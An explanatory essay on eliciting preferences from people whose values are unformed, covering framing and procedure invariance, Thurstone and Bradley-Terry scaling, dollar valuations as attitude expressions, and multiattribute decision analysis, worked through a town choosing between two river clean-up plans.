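# Eliciting preferences from people who lack stable values: direct questioning, decision analysis and framing effects

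## What it means to elicit a preference that is not yet formed

Preference elicitation is the practice of getting people to express what they want. Pollsters ask voters about a policy, doctors ask a patient to choose between two treatments, economists ask what a household would pay for cleaner air, and companies that train AI models pay people to compare a model's answers. Somebody usually acts on the replies. Much of the theory behind the practice assumes that people already have a preference and only need to report it. But since the late 1960s psychologists have gathered evidence that people often have no preference ready on complex or unfamiliar questions, and that their answers then depend partly on how the questioner asks.

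Suppose a town has to choose between two plans for cleaning up its river. Under the dredging plan, contractors would dig the contaminated mud out of the riverbed. Fish would be safe to eat within five years, and each household would pay $120 a year. Under the wetland plan, the town would replant the banks and let clean silt slowly bury the mud. Birds would return and each household would pay $40 a year, but the fish would stay unsafe for twenty years. The council sends an interviewer to ask residents which plan they prefer, but most have never thought about either. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1997), in *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach*, reported testing a new method on a river clean-up because such questions are too complex and novel for conventional surveys.

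A resident's preference is a ranking of the two plans, with dredging above, below or level with wetland. Basic values are the general things the resident cares about, such as health, wildlife, fairness or a manageable household budget. The resident could use these values to work out a ranking. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference or a value. The interviewer might ask for a choice, a rating of each plan from 0 to 100, or the most the household would pay. The form of the answer is called the response mode.

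Economists have mostly preferred to infer what people want from their choices rather than ask them, according to *Elicitation of Preferences*, a volume from a symposium of economists and psychologists. This is nearly impossible for the river, since nobody buys clean-up plans. An analyst could compare the prices of houses beside clean and dirty rivers. But Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, points out that prices reveal values only where buyers are well informed and free to choose, and that a policy based on prices carries today's imperfections into the future.

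A resident has to do several things to answer the interviewer's question. Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides any evaluation into four parts: specifying the question, understanding its terms, articulating a value for that question from more general basic values, and expressing the value in a public form. A resident who thinks that dredging means draining the river has trouble with the second part. One who firmly favours a plan but cannot put a dollar figure on it has trouble with the fourth. The hard case is trouble with the third, when a resident understands both plans but still does not know which one to want.

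### Two requirements on a stable preference

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) sets out two requirements that theories of rational choice place on preferences. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options produce the same preference. If the interviewer tells one street that the fish will be safe in four miles of river out of five, and tells the next street that they will be unsafe in one mile out of five, the difference in wording should not change the answers. When it does, psychologists call this a framing effect. Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of answering produce the same preference order. A resident who chooses the dredging plan over an alternative should also put the higher sum of money on it.

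Physical measurement routinely meets the second requirement. One can find the heavier of two stones by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each separately on a sliding scale, and both methods give the same order. Slovic uses this comparison to show the consistency that is missing when choices and prices give different orders.

The requirements matter because economists usually represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each option one number, with higher numbers for preferred options. This works only if the preferences are complete (of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*). If a resident prefers the dredging plan under one description and the wetland plan under an equivalent one, the dredging plan's number would have to be both higher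 and lower than the wetland plan's, which is impossible.

With procedures the contradiction takes a little longer to appear. Ask the resident for the cash equivalent of each plan, *c*(D) and *c*(W), meaning the sum of money that the resident would find exactly as good as having the plan go ahead. Suppose that the resident chooses D over W but names a higher sum for W. Reading ≻ as "is better than" and ~ as "is exactly as good as", the answers give

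D ≻ W ~ *c*(W) ≻ *c*(D) ~ D.

The first link comes from the choice, the two ~ links from the pricing, and the remaining one from the assumption that people prefer more money to less. Together, the links imply that the dredging plan is better than itself. Slovic, who makes this argument about gambles, concludes that such a person either has circular preferences or expresses a different preference when pricing than when choosing. A theorist could keep the mathematics consistent by giving each plan a separate number for every wording and response mode. But this would be little use to the council, which wants to know which plan its residents prefer and would get a different answer from each questionnaire.

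By 1995 Slovic could point to a sizable body of research in which people broke both requirements.

### Three umpires

Psychologists disagree about what such failures imply. In a 1990 passage that Slovic quotes at the start of his article, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the possibilities with a joke about three baseball umpires, the officials who rule on each pitch. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them.

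On the first umpire's view, a person has a preference much as they have a body temperature, and they report it as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. A resident who ranks the plans one way on Monday and the other way on Friday has given two imperfect readings of one quantity, and the interviewer should take more readings and improve the instrument. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989) supports this view. Labile values are so loosely formed that small changes in the question change the answer. The paper suggests that some values only look labile, because people translate the same inner experience differently onto different response scales.

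The second umpire corresponds to a person who knows their own preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. Such a person would easily satisfy both invariance requirements. This is the easiest of the three positions to refute, since a single clear reversal is enough to show that it is false for that person and that question.

In the third umpire's view, the resident has no preference before answering, so the answer cannot misreport one. The resident forms a preference while answering, from whatever considerations are in mind at the time, and psychologists call the result a constructed preference. If the interviewer asks for a choice, the resident may look for a reason that would satisfy a neighbour and settle on safe fish. If the interviewer asks for a sum of money, the same resident may start from the $40 and $120 on the leaflet and adjust.

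Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fit the third view best. That view is easy to overextend. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, surgical treatments and environments, so it doesn't cover many everyday tastes. People also need not construct preferences from nothing. *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* (2011) accepts that presentation, response mode and mood all affect people's preferences, but adds that preferences also reflect the values a person holds.

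### From articulated values to basic values

A person may already have a preference about breakfast but form one about river mud only when asked. It therefore helps to ask how far the person has got in forming a preference on each question. Fischhoff (1991) observes in *Value Elicitation* that the disciplines that study values start from very different assumptions about what there is to elicit, and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into people's answers.

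Those assumptions form a range. At one end, people hold articulated values, meaning preferences already formed for the specific question. At the other, they hold only basic values and must derive the rest. In between, they hold partly formed perspectives. For example, a resident who fishes may have a settled view about safe fish and another about household bills, without ever having weighed one against the other. Fischhoff opens with two survey questions. One asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy these days. The other asks them to recall the last time in the past month that they tired easily, and to say how much they would have paid to be rid of it that once. Most people have some practice answering the first question, but hardly anyone has put a price on being tired.

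People are most likely to have articulated values where the subject is familiar, they have faced similar choices and lived with the consequences, and the trade-off is simple. Someone who has rented five flats has a fair idea of what a shorter commute is worth. Partial perspectives are more likely where experience covers only some aspects of a question. Where the subject is new, has never had consequences for the person, and involves trade-offs among several unlike goods, the interviewer may be able to rely only on basic values. A research award summary on Grantome, a database of grants, makes much the same distinction. It may be fair to assume that people know their own values for goods they have long experience of valuing. But people may care about a clean environment or their own health without knowing much about how they value it, and may be unable to make even simple trade-offs, let alone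 the ratio comparisons (this is worth three times that) needed for a money value.

Similarly, Fischhoff found that people thinking about contributing to environmental causes on a limited budget understood the general issue but had difficulty applying it to specific cases. A resident who holds only basic values is in roughly the same position.

Someone who has thought long and hard can also give unstable answers. Consider a resident who knows both plans in detail, worries about the families who eat the fish, and worries equally about neighbours for whom another $80 a year is a real burden. This resident's values are fully formed, but they conflict. In *Value Uncertainty and Value Instability*, Sahlin and colleagues stress that two people may agree on all the known facts and still be uncertain about their goals. More information and time should help a resident whose values are unformed, but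 they may do nothing for one whose values conflict, or may sharpen the conflict.

In practice the two conditions are hard to separate, and a chapter whose principal author was Fischhoff treats them as one, describing the difficulty of assessing one's own values as a difficulty in making trade-offs between competing objectives. A small change in the offer can help to tell a torn resident from an indifferent one. If the dredging plan becomes a dollar cheaper, a resident who was exactly indifferent should now prefer it, while one who is torn will probably stay torn. If the resident does stay torn, their preferences are incomplete, and the utility function fails for a reason unrelated to the wording of the question. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, thought this might be normal, since people have many goals that share no common scale and there may be nothing for them to maximise.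 According to Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences*, Robin Gregory tries to establish when a trade-off is merely difficult, so that a decision aid may help, and when it is taboo, so that others must respect the person's refusal to make it.

### Why elicitation is not a neutral tool

If some people have no preference before they are asked, the elicitation procedure has a different role. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) argued this in *Knowing What You Want*, challenging what they called an article of faith in their own field, the assumption that people have reasonably well-defined opinions that careful questioning will bring out. On that assumption, an elicitation procedure is a neutral tool that only directs attention to the question. *Measuring Labile Values*, a report on the same theme, identifies a related assumption that people can express their values in whatever form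 is most convenient for the elicitor.

But an interviewer who asks for an answer generally gets one, whether or not the respondent had a view. When the respondent's own values do not determine the answer, features of the procedure can. Fischhoff and colleagues name several ways this happens. A procedure can add random error by confusing people, as a rating scale from 0 to 1,000 might confuse our residents. It can add systematic error by hinting at the correct response, as when the interviewer begins with a photograph of dead fish. It can also produce unduly extreme judgements by suggesting that people's opinions are clearer than they are. A request for an exact sum implies that a sensible person would have one in mind, so a resident with a faint leaning says $85, and the council mistakes this for a firm view.

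If the council acts on such answers, it may dredge when caution would have suited its residents better, or hold back when they needed it to act. It may also never find out that the residents' views were half-formed and needed more work.

The word "error" is a little awkward here, because an answer can be wrong only if there is a standard to judge it by, and the argument concerns people with no ready preference. Basic values can provide that standard. If a resident cares far more about health than about money, and a badly built question leads them to choose the cheap plan, they have gone wrong by their own values even though they had never ranked the plans. Where the basic values themselves conflict, this standard may not single out any one answer. The argument also applies only to people who do not know what they want, and it takes experiments to find out how many people and questions fit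 that description.

Better wording alone will not remove the difficulty. A vague question ("Do you favour a cleaner river?") leaves residents guessing about the alternatives and who pays. A fully detailed question may be so complex and unfamiliar that it makes the answers labile. Fischhoff concludes that one must either fit the question to the respondents, by finding out what they have already thought about and simplifying the rest, or prepare the respondents for the question, with discussion, alternative perspectives and time to think. The second approach makes the interviewer a participant. The early work on labile values accepted this, suggesting that there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure in which the elicitor admits to helping create the values. It offered no guarantee that even great care would resolve deep inconsistencies.

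Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic returned to the subject a quarter of a century later in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006). They argued that people cannot know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so they infer it from their basic values, using cues that may be meant to help them, to manipulate them, or neither. A counsellor who understands those cues can help someone learn what they want, and an advertiser can use the same understanding to sell them something.

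### Two traditions

Fischhoff describes two streams of research on these problems that later converged. One began in psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, and led to the measurement of attitudes. In this psychophysical approach, researchers ask people directly and treat the answer as a measurement of an inner quantity, although, as Thurstone and Chave noted in *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929), social values have no physical measure, such as length or weight, to check the answer against. The other stream began in decision theory and led to decision analysis and to behavioural research on how people decide. In its decision-analytic approach, researchers help people derive a preference by naming their objectives, scoring each option on them and weighing the objectives against one another. A researcher can belong to both traditions. Fischhoff, who did much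 to cast doubt on direct questions, reports environmental studies from each in the same chapter.

In the river town, an interviewer from the first tradition would ask residents to rate the two plans, and would focus on clear wording, a well-made scale and consistency checks. An interviewer from the second would ask what residents want from a river and what they would give up to get it before raising the plans.

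## The case for asking people directly

Psychophysics began with a question about the senses: how much heavier must a weight become before a person notices? In the 1830s the anatomist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the answer depends on the starting weight. Elke Weber (2005), in *Perception Matters*, an introduction to the field for economists, gives his law as

Δ*I* / *I* = *k*,

where *I* is the starting intensity, Δ*I* is the smallest change that a person notices, and *k* is a constant for the sense in question. If *k* is 0.02 for lifted weights, someone holding 100 grams notices 2 grams more, but someone holding a kilogram notices only 20 grams more.

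This law concerns physical quantities alone. Gustav Fechner, a physicist and philosopher, used it to measure sensation itself by treating each just noticeable step as one unit. Every step multiplies the intensity by 1 + *k*, so the number of steps *S* from the faintest noticeable intensity *I*₀ up to *I* is

*S* = ln(*I* / *I*₀) / ln(1 + *k*).

With *k* at 0.02, about 35 steps separate 100 grams from 200, and another 35 separate 200 from 400. Sensation therefore grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, and each doubling adds the same amount. Dzhafarov and Colonius note that critics have accused Fechner of confused concepts and faulty mathematics ever since he published. But later researchers kept his central idea that one can measure something private by recording how well people tell things apart.

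### From sensation to opinion

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, realised that this idea does not need a physical stimulus. People broadly agree on which specimens of handwriting are excellent, though they would struggle to link excellence to any measurement of the script. Thurstone showed people two specimens and asked which was better. He preferred this to asking how good a single specimen was because, as he explained in *The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 address, people differ too much in their use of superlatives.

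Thurstone applied the same thinking to politics and morals. His paper *Attitudes Can Be Measured* distinguishes an attitude, meaning everything a person feels and thinks about a topic, from an opinion, which is the attitude put into words. An opinion is only an index of the attitude, as a thermometer reading is an index of a room's temperature. People lie or soften their words out of courtesy, and their actions can mislead too. Thurstone regarded this as ordinary measurement error. Investigators never observe the true value directly, so they infer it from the agreement among several indices.

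He attached conditions to this. An attitude scale can measure only one thing, which must run from less to more. A scale about the American prohibition of alcohol might run from complete freedom to complete restriction, and the opinion that prohibition has increased smoking doesn't belong on it. Investigators should also ask only where people can speak freely. A church school that surveyed its students about the church could hardly expect honest answers. And because attitudes change, investigators need to know the scale's error before they interpret a difference between two surveys as a change in attitude.

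### Turning comparisons into distances

Thurstone's main technical contribution was a way of converting choices into distances on a scale. Suppose that options A and B have fixed positions *s*(A) and *s*(B) on some inner scale, but that a person's impression of each varies randomly from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option makes the better impression at the time. If the impressions follow normal curves, with standard deviations σ₁ for A and σ₂ for B and correlation *r*, the law that Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out in 1927 is

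*s*(A) − *s*(B) = *x* √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂).

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. A table of the normal curve converts the proportion of comparisons that A wins into the multiplier *x*. Thurstone described five cases of the law, with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the impressions are uncorrelated and equally variable. If A wins 75% of comparisons, *x* is 0.67, so the gap is 0.67 standard deviations of the difference. Thurstone instead used the standard deviation of the impressions of a single option as his unit, which multiplies the figure by √2 to give 0.95.

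In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model that uses a logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*s*(A) − *s*(B)])).

Rearranging gives *s*(A) − *s*(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. If P is 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. AI developers often use this formula to train reward models, which predict the outputs people will prefer.

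| Share preferring A | Thurstone, Case V (standard deviations of the difference) | Bradley-Terry (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 |

The columns differ mainly in their units. In both, nine percentage points near the top of the range cover more distance than twenty-five points near the middle. Estimates near the top are also less reliable, because a fall from 99% to 98% shortens the Thurstone gap by about 0.27, while a fall from 55% to 54% shortens it by less than 0.03. Thurstone therefore gave extreme proportions less weight.

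These models make testable predictions because distances along a line have to add up. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, then about 91% should prefer A to C under Case V, and 90% under Bradley-Terry. A survey that found only 60% would be strong evidence against a single scale. Ten options make 45 pairs but only nine gaps to estimate, which leaves plenty of data for testing the fit.

The distance inferred from a preference percentage depends on whether the options have equal spread and whether judgements of them are correlated, and a single percentage cannot settle either question. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* works through three specimens, A, B and C, each with 1.5 times the spread of the one before. Although 71% of judgements favour B over A and 71% favour C over B, the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. Judgements may be correlated because someone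 in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens at once. If the correlation *r* were 0.5, a 75% preference would imply a gap of 0.67 of one option's spread, rather than the 0.95 given by Case V.

Thurstone stated the law for one observer who judges the same pair many times, but researchers often ask many people once each, as in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, which applied Case V to a group. Thurstone thought this was safe as long as prejudices did not split the group. The river town might well be split. If 75% of residents choose dredging over the wetland, the calculated gap is 0.67 whether every resident leans towards dredging but wavers, or three quarters are certain they prefer dredging and the rest are equally certain they prefer the wetland.

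Both models assume a stable inner quantity plus random error. Thurstone called the psychological scale an artificial construct, without claiming to have found it in the brain, and used experiments to test whether it gave consistent results. In one experiment, several hundred men took under five minutes to rate forty foods using nine descriptive phrases. They also marked what they would choose from sixteen menus. Thurstone and his colleagues used the ratings alone to predict the share of men who would pick each of 56 menu items. Their predictions were off by 8 percentage points for a choice between roast beef and fried chicken, and by no more than 3 to 4 points for anything else. That is impressive for five minutes of questioning, but most of the men presumably had articulated values about food from years of eating it. Ratings of an unfamiliar river plan might predict choices much less accurately.

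### Asking for a number

The psychologist S. S. Stevens took a more direct route. In his method of magnitude estimation, the experimenter might play a tone, call its loudness 10, and ask the listener to give other tones numbers in proportion, so that a tone twice as loud gets 20. The number given to the reference tone is called the modulus. After dozens of such experiments Stevens proposed a new law in 1957:

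*S* = *aI*ᵇ.

Stevens also stated the principle in words, saying that equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios. Under Fechner's law, doubling the stimulus adds a fixed amount to the sensation, while under Stevens's it multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor. The exponent *b* is about one third for brightness, so a light has to be eight times as intense to look twice as bright. *Stevens' Power Law*, a teaching page from the Rochester Institute of Technology, gives an exponent of 1 for the perceived length of lines. The exponent exceeds 1 where sensation grows faster than the stimulus.

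The number a listener gives depends on how loud the tone seemed and on how that listener uses numbers. Exponents from magnitude estimates are typically about twice as large as those from category ratings of the same stimuli. *Reconciling Fechner and Stevens* suggests that people spread their numbers too widely when they estimate magnitudes. *What are we estimating* (2016) notes that power laws also seem to fit averages across people better than they fit individuals. A psychophysicist would try to correct for these habits before drawing conclusions about the sensation.

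The modulus matters a good deal for questions about money. Without a modulus, one listener might call three tones 10, 20 and 40, while another calls them 3, 6 and 12. They agree exactly about the ratios, and the first listener's larger numbers don't show that the tones sound louder to that person.

### Keeping the question from deciding the answer

Researchers in this tradition know that questions influence answers, and they have standard ways to limit this. The effect of order is the easiest to deal with. Suppose that naming a plan first increases its lead over the other by *d* on the scale. If interviewers always name dredging first, its measured lead is too large by *d*. If half the residents hear dredging first and half hear the wetland first, dredging's measured lead is *s* + *d* in one group and *s* − *d* in the other, where *s* is its lead without the order effect. The average is *s*.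 This method, called counterbalancing, also reveals the size of *d*, but it removes the bias completely only if order has the same effect in both directions.

Researchers can test the effect of wording by asking a question in several ways and seeing what stays the same. Thurstone described a master's thesis in which five groups judged the same pairs of nationalities but answered different questions. One group said which nationality they would rather associate with, another which they would rather have as a fellow student, and another which they would rather have their sister marry. The percentages looked quite different, but the rank order was essentially the same, so the wording affected how sharply people distinguished the nationalities much more than how they ranked them. Thurstone gave no correlations in the address, and the test was fairly easy to pass because all five questions concerned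 social closeness.

Unfamiliar response modes also cause problems. For example, a resident who rates the first plan at 95 out of 100 has little room to rate a better one higher. A few practice items unrelated to the river let people learn the range before their answers count. Researchers can also anchor a scale by attaching a phrase or a sample to each point, so that a given rating means roughly the same to everyone. Thurstone used phrases to anchor ratings of food, and a modulus anchors numerical ratings.

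Averaging reduces the remaining error, provided that the error is random. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 residents has a standard error of 2 points, and the average of 400 has a standard error of 1. But if a photograph of dead fish raises every resident's rating by ten points, the average of 400 will be ten points too high, even though its standard error is still only 1.

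Asking for comparisons also helps, where possible. Elke Weber reports that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones and make them more consistently. In experiments she cites, irrelevant numbers changed how much money people demanded to give something up, but their relative judgements stayed consistent.

### Thirty-four causes of death

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1979), in *Images of disaster*, asked people how serious a loss to society one death from each of 34 causes would be. According to Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, respondents compared each death with a standard monetary loss and said how many times more or less serious it was. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another.

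If people had a sum in mind for a death, the two groups should have given very different multipliers. A person who put a death from alcohol at $910,000 would answer 0.91 against the larger standard and 91 against the smaller one. The average multipliers for alcohol were 0.91 and 0.89 (geometric means, which suit ratios). Across the 34 causes, the two groups' averages were almost identical and correlated at .94. Smoking and alcohol were judged the least serious causes, and pesticides and nuclear accidents the most serious.

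Two groups, working from standards a hundred times apart, gave nearly the same ratios for a long list of varied unpleasant things. That is an excellent result for a psychophysicist, but it is close to useless for an official who needs a figure in dollars, because one group implied that a death from alcohol costs society $910,000 and the other implied $8,900.

Both conclusions can be true. Gregory and colleagues suggest that respondents had reliable views about how serious the deaths were relative to one another, but did not hold those views in the form of money. They allow that there may be other explanations. Respondents could, for instance, have taken the standard as a hint about what a typical death is worth, but that would hardly make the dollar figures more reliable. When people rate sounds, an experimenter can call a reference tone 10 or 1,000 without changing the ratios, because the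 tone stays the same. Here the reference loss itself changed, yet respondents treated $10,000 and $1,000,000 almost as different labels for the same loss.

Most of the data in *Images of disaster* came from a survey at the University of Oregon and another of members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, in Eugene, Oregon. Slovic and colleagues did not sample the general public, and other people might rank nuclear accidents lower. But there is less reason to think they would be much better at noticing a hundredfold change in the standard.

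### Dollars as a way of expressing an attitude

Twenty years later, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, proposed a theory that would account for this pattern. They were interested in contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for a good that is not sold, and in the punitive damages that juries impose on companies. They argued that people in both situations use dollars to express an attitude, and that the core of the attitude is how strongly they like or dislike something. They write any such answer as

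*X* = *A* + *S* + *e*,

where *A* is the underlying feeling, *S* is whatever is specific to the kind of answer requested, and *e* is error. If *A* is by far the largest part, then quite different questions should rank things in much the same order.

Different ways of asking people about the same issues produce largely similar rankings. Kahneman and Ritov asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum about 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Each visitor answered one type of question about some of the issues: how much they would pay towards a remedy, how strongly they would support it politically, how important the problem was, or how much satisfaction they would expect from contributing. The four rankings of average answers correlated at between .76 and .87. The reliabilities of the individual measures were only .85 to .90, so the correlations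 could not have been much higher. A study of 28 lawsuits over dangerous products found a similar pattern among 899 people eligible for jury service. Their median awards correlated at .80 with other people's ratings of outrage and at .92 with ratings of how severely to punish the company.

The specific part, *S*, was smaller but made sense. People were no more outraged by a large company than by a small one, but they awarded more against it, presumably because a small fine would barely affect it.

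Such high correlations are between the averages of large groups. Kahneman and colleagues also cite a study in which 190 people each valued five environmental goods in several ways. For the median person, sums of money correlated at .51 with ratings, and different ratings correlated with one another at .69.

Dollar answers are noisier because, as Kahneman and colleagues point out, a question about dollars is magnitude estimation without a modulus. Nobody tells respondents what sum goes with a standard problem, so they each pick their own level. In a simple model, a person's answer is *m* × *v*, where *v* is the strength of a feeling that most people share and *m* is a personal multiplier. Someone with a low *m* might answer $10, $20 and $40 to three problems, while someone with a high *m* answers $100, $200 and $400. The large differences between people then hide the smaller differences between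 problems.

The lawsuit data fit this account well. Differences between the cases explained 49% of the variance in punishment ratings but only 6% of the variance in dollar awards. Taking logarithms, which turns *m* into an additive constant, raised the 6% to 42%. Replacing each person's awards with their ranks, which removes *m* altogether, raised it to 51%. So the dollar awards contained good information about which cases were worse, but Kahneman and colleagues saw no reason to think they contained anything useful that a rating would not supply more simply and accurately.

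Kahneman and colleagues found that the sums people state usually correlate weakly, or not at all, with income and signs of involvement. This counts against the argument an economist might make that *m* is meaningful because richer households and keener birdwatchers really would pay more. But Kahneman and colleagues conceded that nobody yet had the data to say how much of *m* was arbitrary.

One proposed remedy still questions people directly but doesn't ask them for dollar values, the task they do worst. Experts and politicians would agree once on dollar values for a small set of imagined cases of environmental damage. After a real oil spill, a survey would ask people to compare it with those cases, probably by rating importance or political support, and its place among them would determine its dollar value. Respondents would have little say over the amount of money, which some of them might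 resent.

Kahneman and colleagues defend asking people about their attitudes, but think it a mistake to treat the answers as preferences in the sense used in economic theory. They deny that people have one stable ranking of public issues, partly because people can rank the same two issues one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them, which is called a preference reversal.

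### What direct questions do well

The clearest advantage of asking people directly is that it costs less. Decision analysis needs an analyst to work through the whole procedure with each group of stakeholders. Gregory and colleagues recommend it for valuing nature, but they acknowledge the common complaint that it takes as much art as science and that few people are good at it. Suppose the council can pay for 60 hours of interviews. It could spend two hours with each of 30 residents, or five minutes with each of 720. With the same 20-point spread in ratings as before, the standard error would be about 3.7 points for the small sample and 0.7 for the large one.

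Fixed questions also make answers comparable across groups and over time. Thurstone gave high school students in small Illinois towns many pairs of offences and asked which offence in each pair was more serious, shortly before they saw a film about a gambler's life. He repeated the questions a few days after the film and again about six months later. The students judged gambling a much more serious offence after the film, and in many experiments of this kind only half of the effect had worn off within six months. In a Chicago school, where the students saw films all the time, a film had very little effect. These comparisons would not have been possible if an interviewer had adapted the questions to each student.

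The questioner's influence is another reason to ask directly. *Knowing What You Want* argues that elicitation is never neutral for people with unformed values, and a defender of direct questions can accept that. A short printed question has some influence, but everyone gets the same question, anyone can read it afterwards, and researchers can vary it to see how much it matters. An analyst who spends two hours helping a resident sort out objectives has many more chances to steer, and may steer each resident differently. Gregory and colleagues admit that their own method would affect people's values in ways they could not know exactly, and they rely on a written record to let others check.

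Sometimes, too, the unassisted answer is the one that matters. Thurstone observed that people can firmly dislike communism while being confused about what it is, and that their dislike is still a psychological fact. If the river plans go to a vote next week, the council needs to know how residents feel now, including any feelings based on misunderstandings. Answers given after two hours of careful discussion would reflect a better-informed view than voters will have.

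## The case for building preferences from basic values

If the council is still deciding which plan to put to the vote, what residents would want after taking in the details is more useful to it than their first thoughts. Decision analysts offer to help residents work that out. They assume that residents already know that dead fish are bad, that bills are a burden and that a neighbour's job matters, and that the hard part is combining these judgments. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney called the method "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex to handle informally.

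Multiattribute value analysis is the branch of decision analysis that deals with several objectives at once. Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out its theory in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), and Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards connected it with the psychology of judgement in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986). Its central result, as Gregory and colleagues summarise it, is that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, an analyst can assign numbers to the parts of each option and find a rule for combining them that gives the higher total to the option the person prefers.

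### Ends, means and measures

An analyst begins by asking residents what would make a clean-up good or bad. The analyst can start from a broad aim, such as a healthy town, and ask how the town would achieve it, or put the two plans side by side and ask which differences matter. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009), suspect that starting from broad aims produces lists that are hard to relate to particular options, while starting from the options produces lists that apply only to those options. Either way, the analyst can arrange the answers as a value tree, with broad objectives at the top and measurable ones at the bottom. Bond, Carlson and Keeney found in *Generating Objectives* (2008) that people leave out nearly half of their own objectives, so analysts often bring a checklist as well.

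Some of what people list will be means rather than ends. If a resident says "get rid of the mud", the analyst asks why and learns that the mud poisons the fish, which herons and families eat. Wildlife and safe food are the ends. If mud removal stayed on the list beside them, the dredging plan would get credit twice for one benefit, and the wetland plan would lose points for leaving mud in place even after clean silt had made it harmless. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives a similar example of a house buyer who wants a park and a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about either once the other is there. Both serve the same end, so the analyst replaces them with a single objective, having somewhere nearby to exercise.

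A list of ends can also help people think of better options. *Creating Policy Alternatives Using Stakeholder Values* describes a workshop in Sabah, Malaysia, that developed policies from the participants' objectives. In the river town, someone who sees "safe fish" and "low bills" on the same list might suggest dredging only the half-mile where people fish, an option that a survey offering two plans would not have produced.

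Each objective then needs an attribute, a measure that one can read from a description of the plan. Suppose residents settle on wildlife, household bills and local jobs. The attributes are the percentage of river habitat restored, dollars per household per year, and jobs lost. The dredging plan (Plan A) restores 80% of the habitat, costs $120, and loses 10 jobs because the work closes the boatyards. The wetland plan (Plan B) restores 50%, costs $40 and loses no jobs. The analyst also sets a range for each attribute, here 0 to 100%, $0 to $200 and 0 to 20 jobs. Gregory and colleagues insist that the range cover every level that could reasonably occur and stay fixed afterwards.

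### Putting a value on each level

A value function assigns a number to each level of an attribute, with 0 for the worst level in the range and 1 (or 100) for the best. The numbers in between represent strength of preference as well as order. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards give the example of a young doctor who rates five cities as places to work: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. On these ratings, moving from Boston to San Francisco would be a bigger improvement for the doctor than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago.

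For an attribute that varies continuously, the analyst looks for the midvalue, the level that gives half of the total improvement, and then for the midvalue of each half, until there are enough points to draw a curve, which need not be straight. Morton's house buyer loses 50 points of value when the price rises from £180,000 to £220,000, but only about 30 when it rises from £120,000 to £160,000. To keep the river example simple, suppose that the resident's values are all linear. The dredging plan then scores 0.8 for habitat, 0.4 for cost and 0.5 for jobs, while the wetland plan scores 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

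Many economists distrust this step, because nobody's choices reveal that one improvement is twice as big as another. The economist Mark Machina wrote that he would answer such a question by asking what it meant. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, present the dispute as an argument between themselves, with Smith as the sceptic. The question can be put entirely in terms of trade-offs. Half restoration is the midvalue if the resident would accept the same rise in the bill to go from no restoration to half as to go from half to full. Hardly anyone asks it that way, because it is hard to answer. Dyer defends the simpler question on the grounds that people seem quite willing to compare improvements, even where no money is involved.

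### Swing weights

The scores for habitat, cost and jobs are not yet comparable. Morton likens them to sums in different currencies, with the weights as exchange rates. Morton and Fasolo consider it meaningless to set the weights by asking how important wildlife is compared with money. They refuse to answer such questions because a sensible answer depends on how much wildlife and how much money is involved. A swing weight avoids this problem because it measures how much it matters to move from the worst to the best level of a stated range.

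Morton elicits swing weights by asking the resident to imagine a fairy godmother and a plan that is as bad as possible on every attribute, with no habitat restored, a bill of $200 and 20 jobs lost. The godmother will improve one attribute at a time from worst to best, but she doesn't know how many wishes she can grant, so the resident has to rank them. The resident wishes first for full restoration and rates that swing 100. The resident then wishes for a lower bill, which is 40% as valuable as the first wish, and finally for the jobs to be saved, which is 20% as valuable. Dividing 100, 40 and 20 by their total of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

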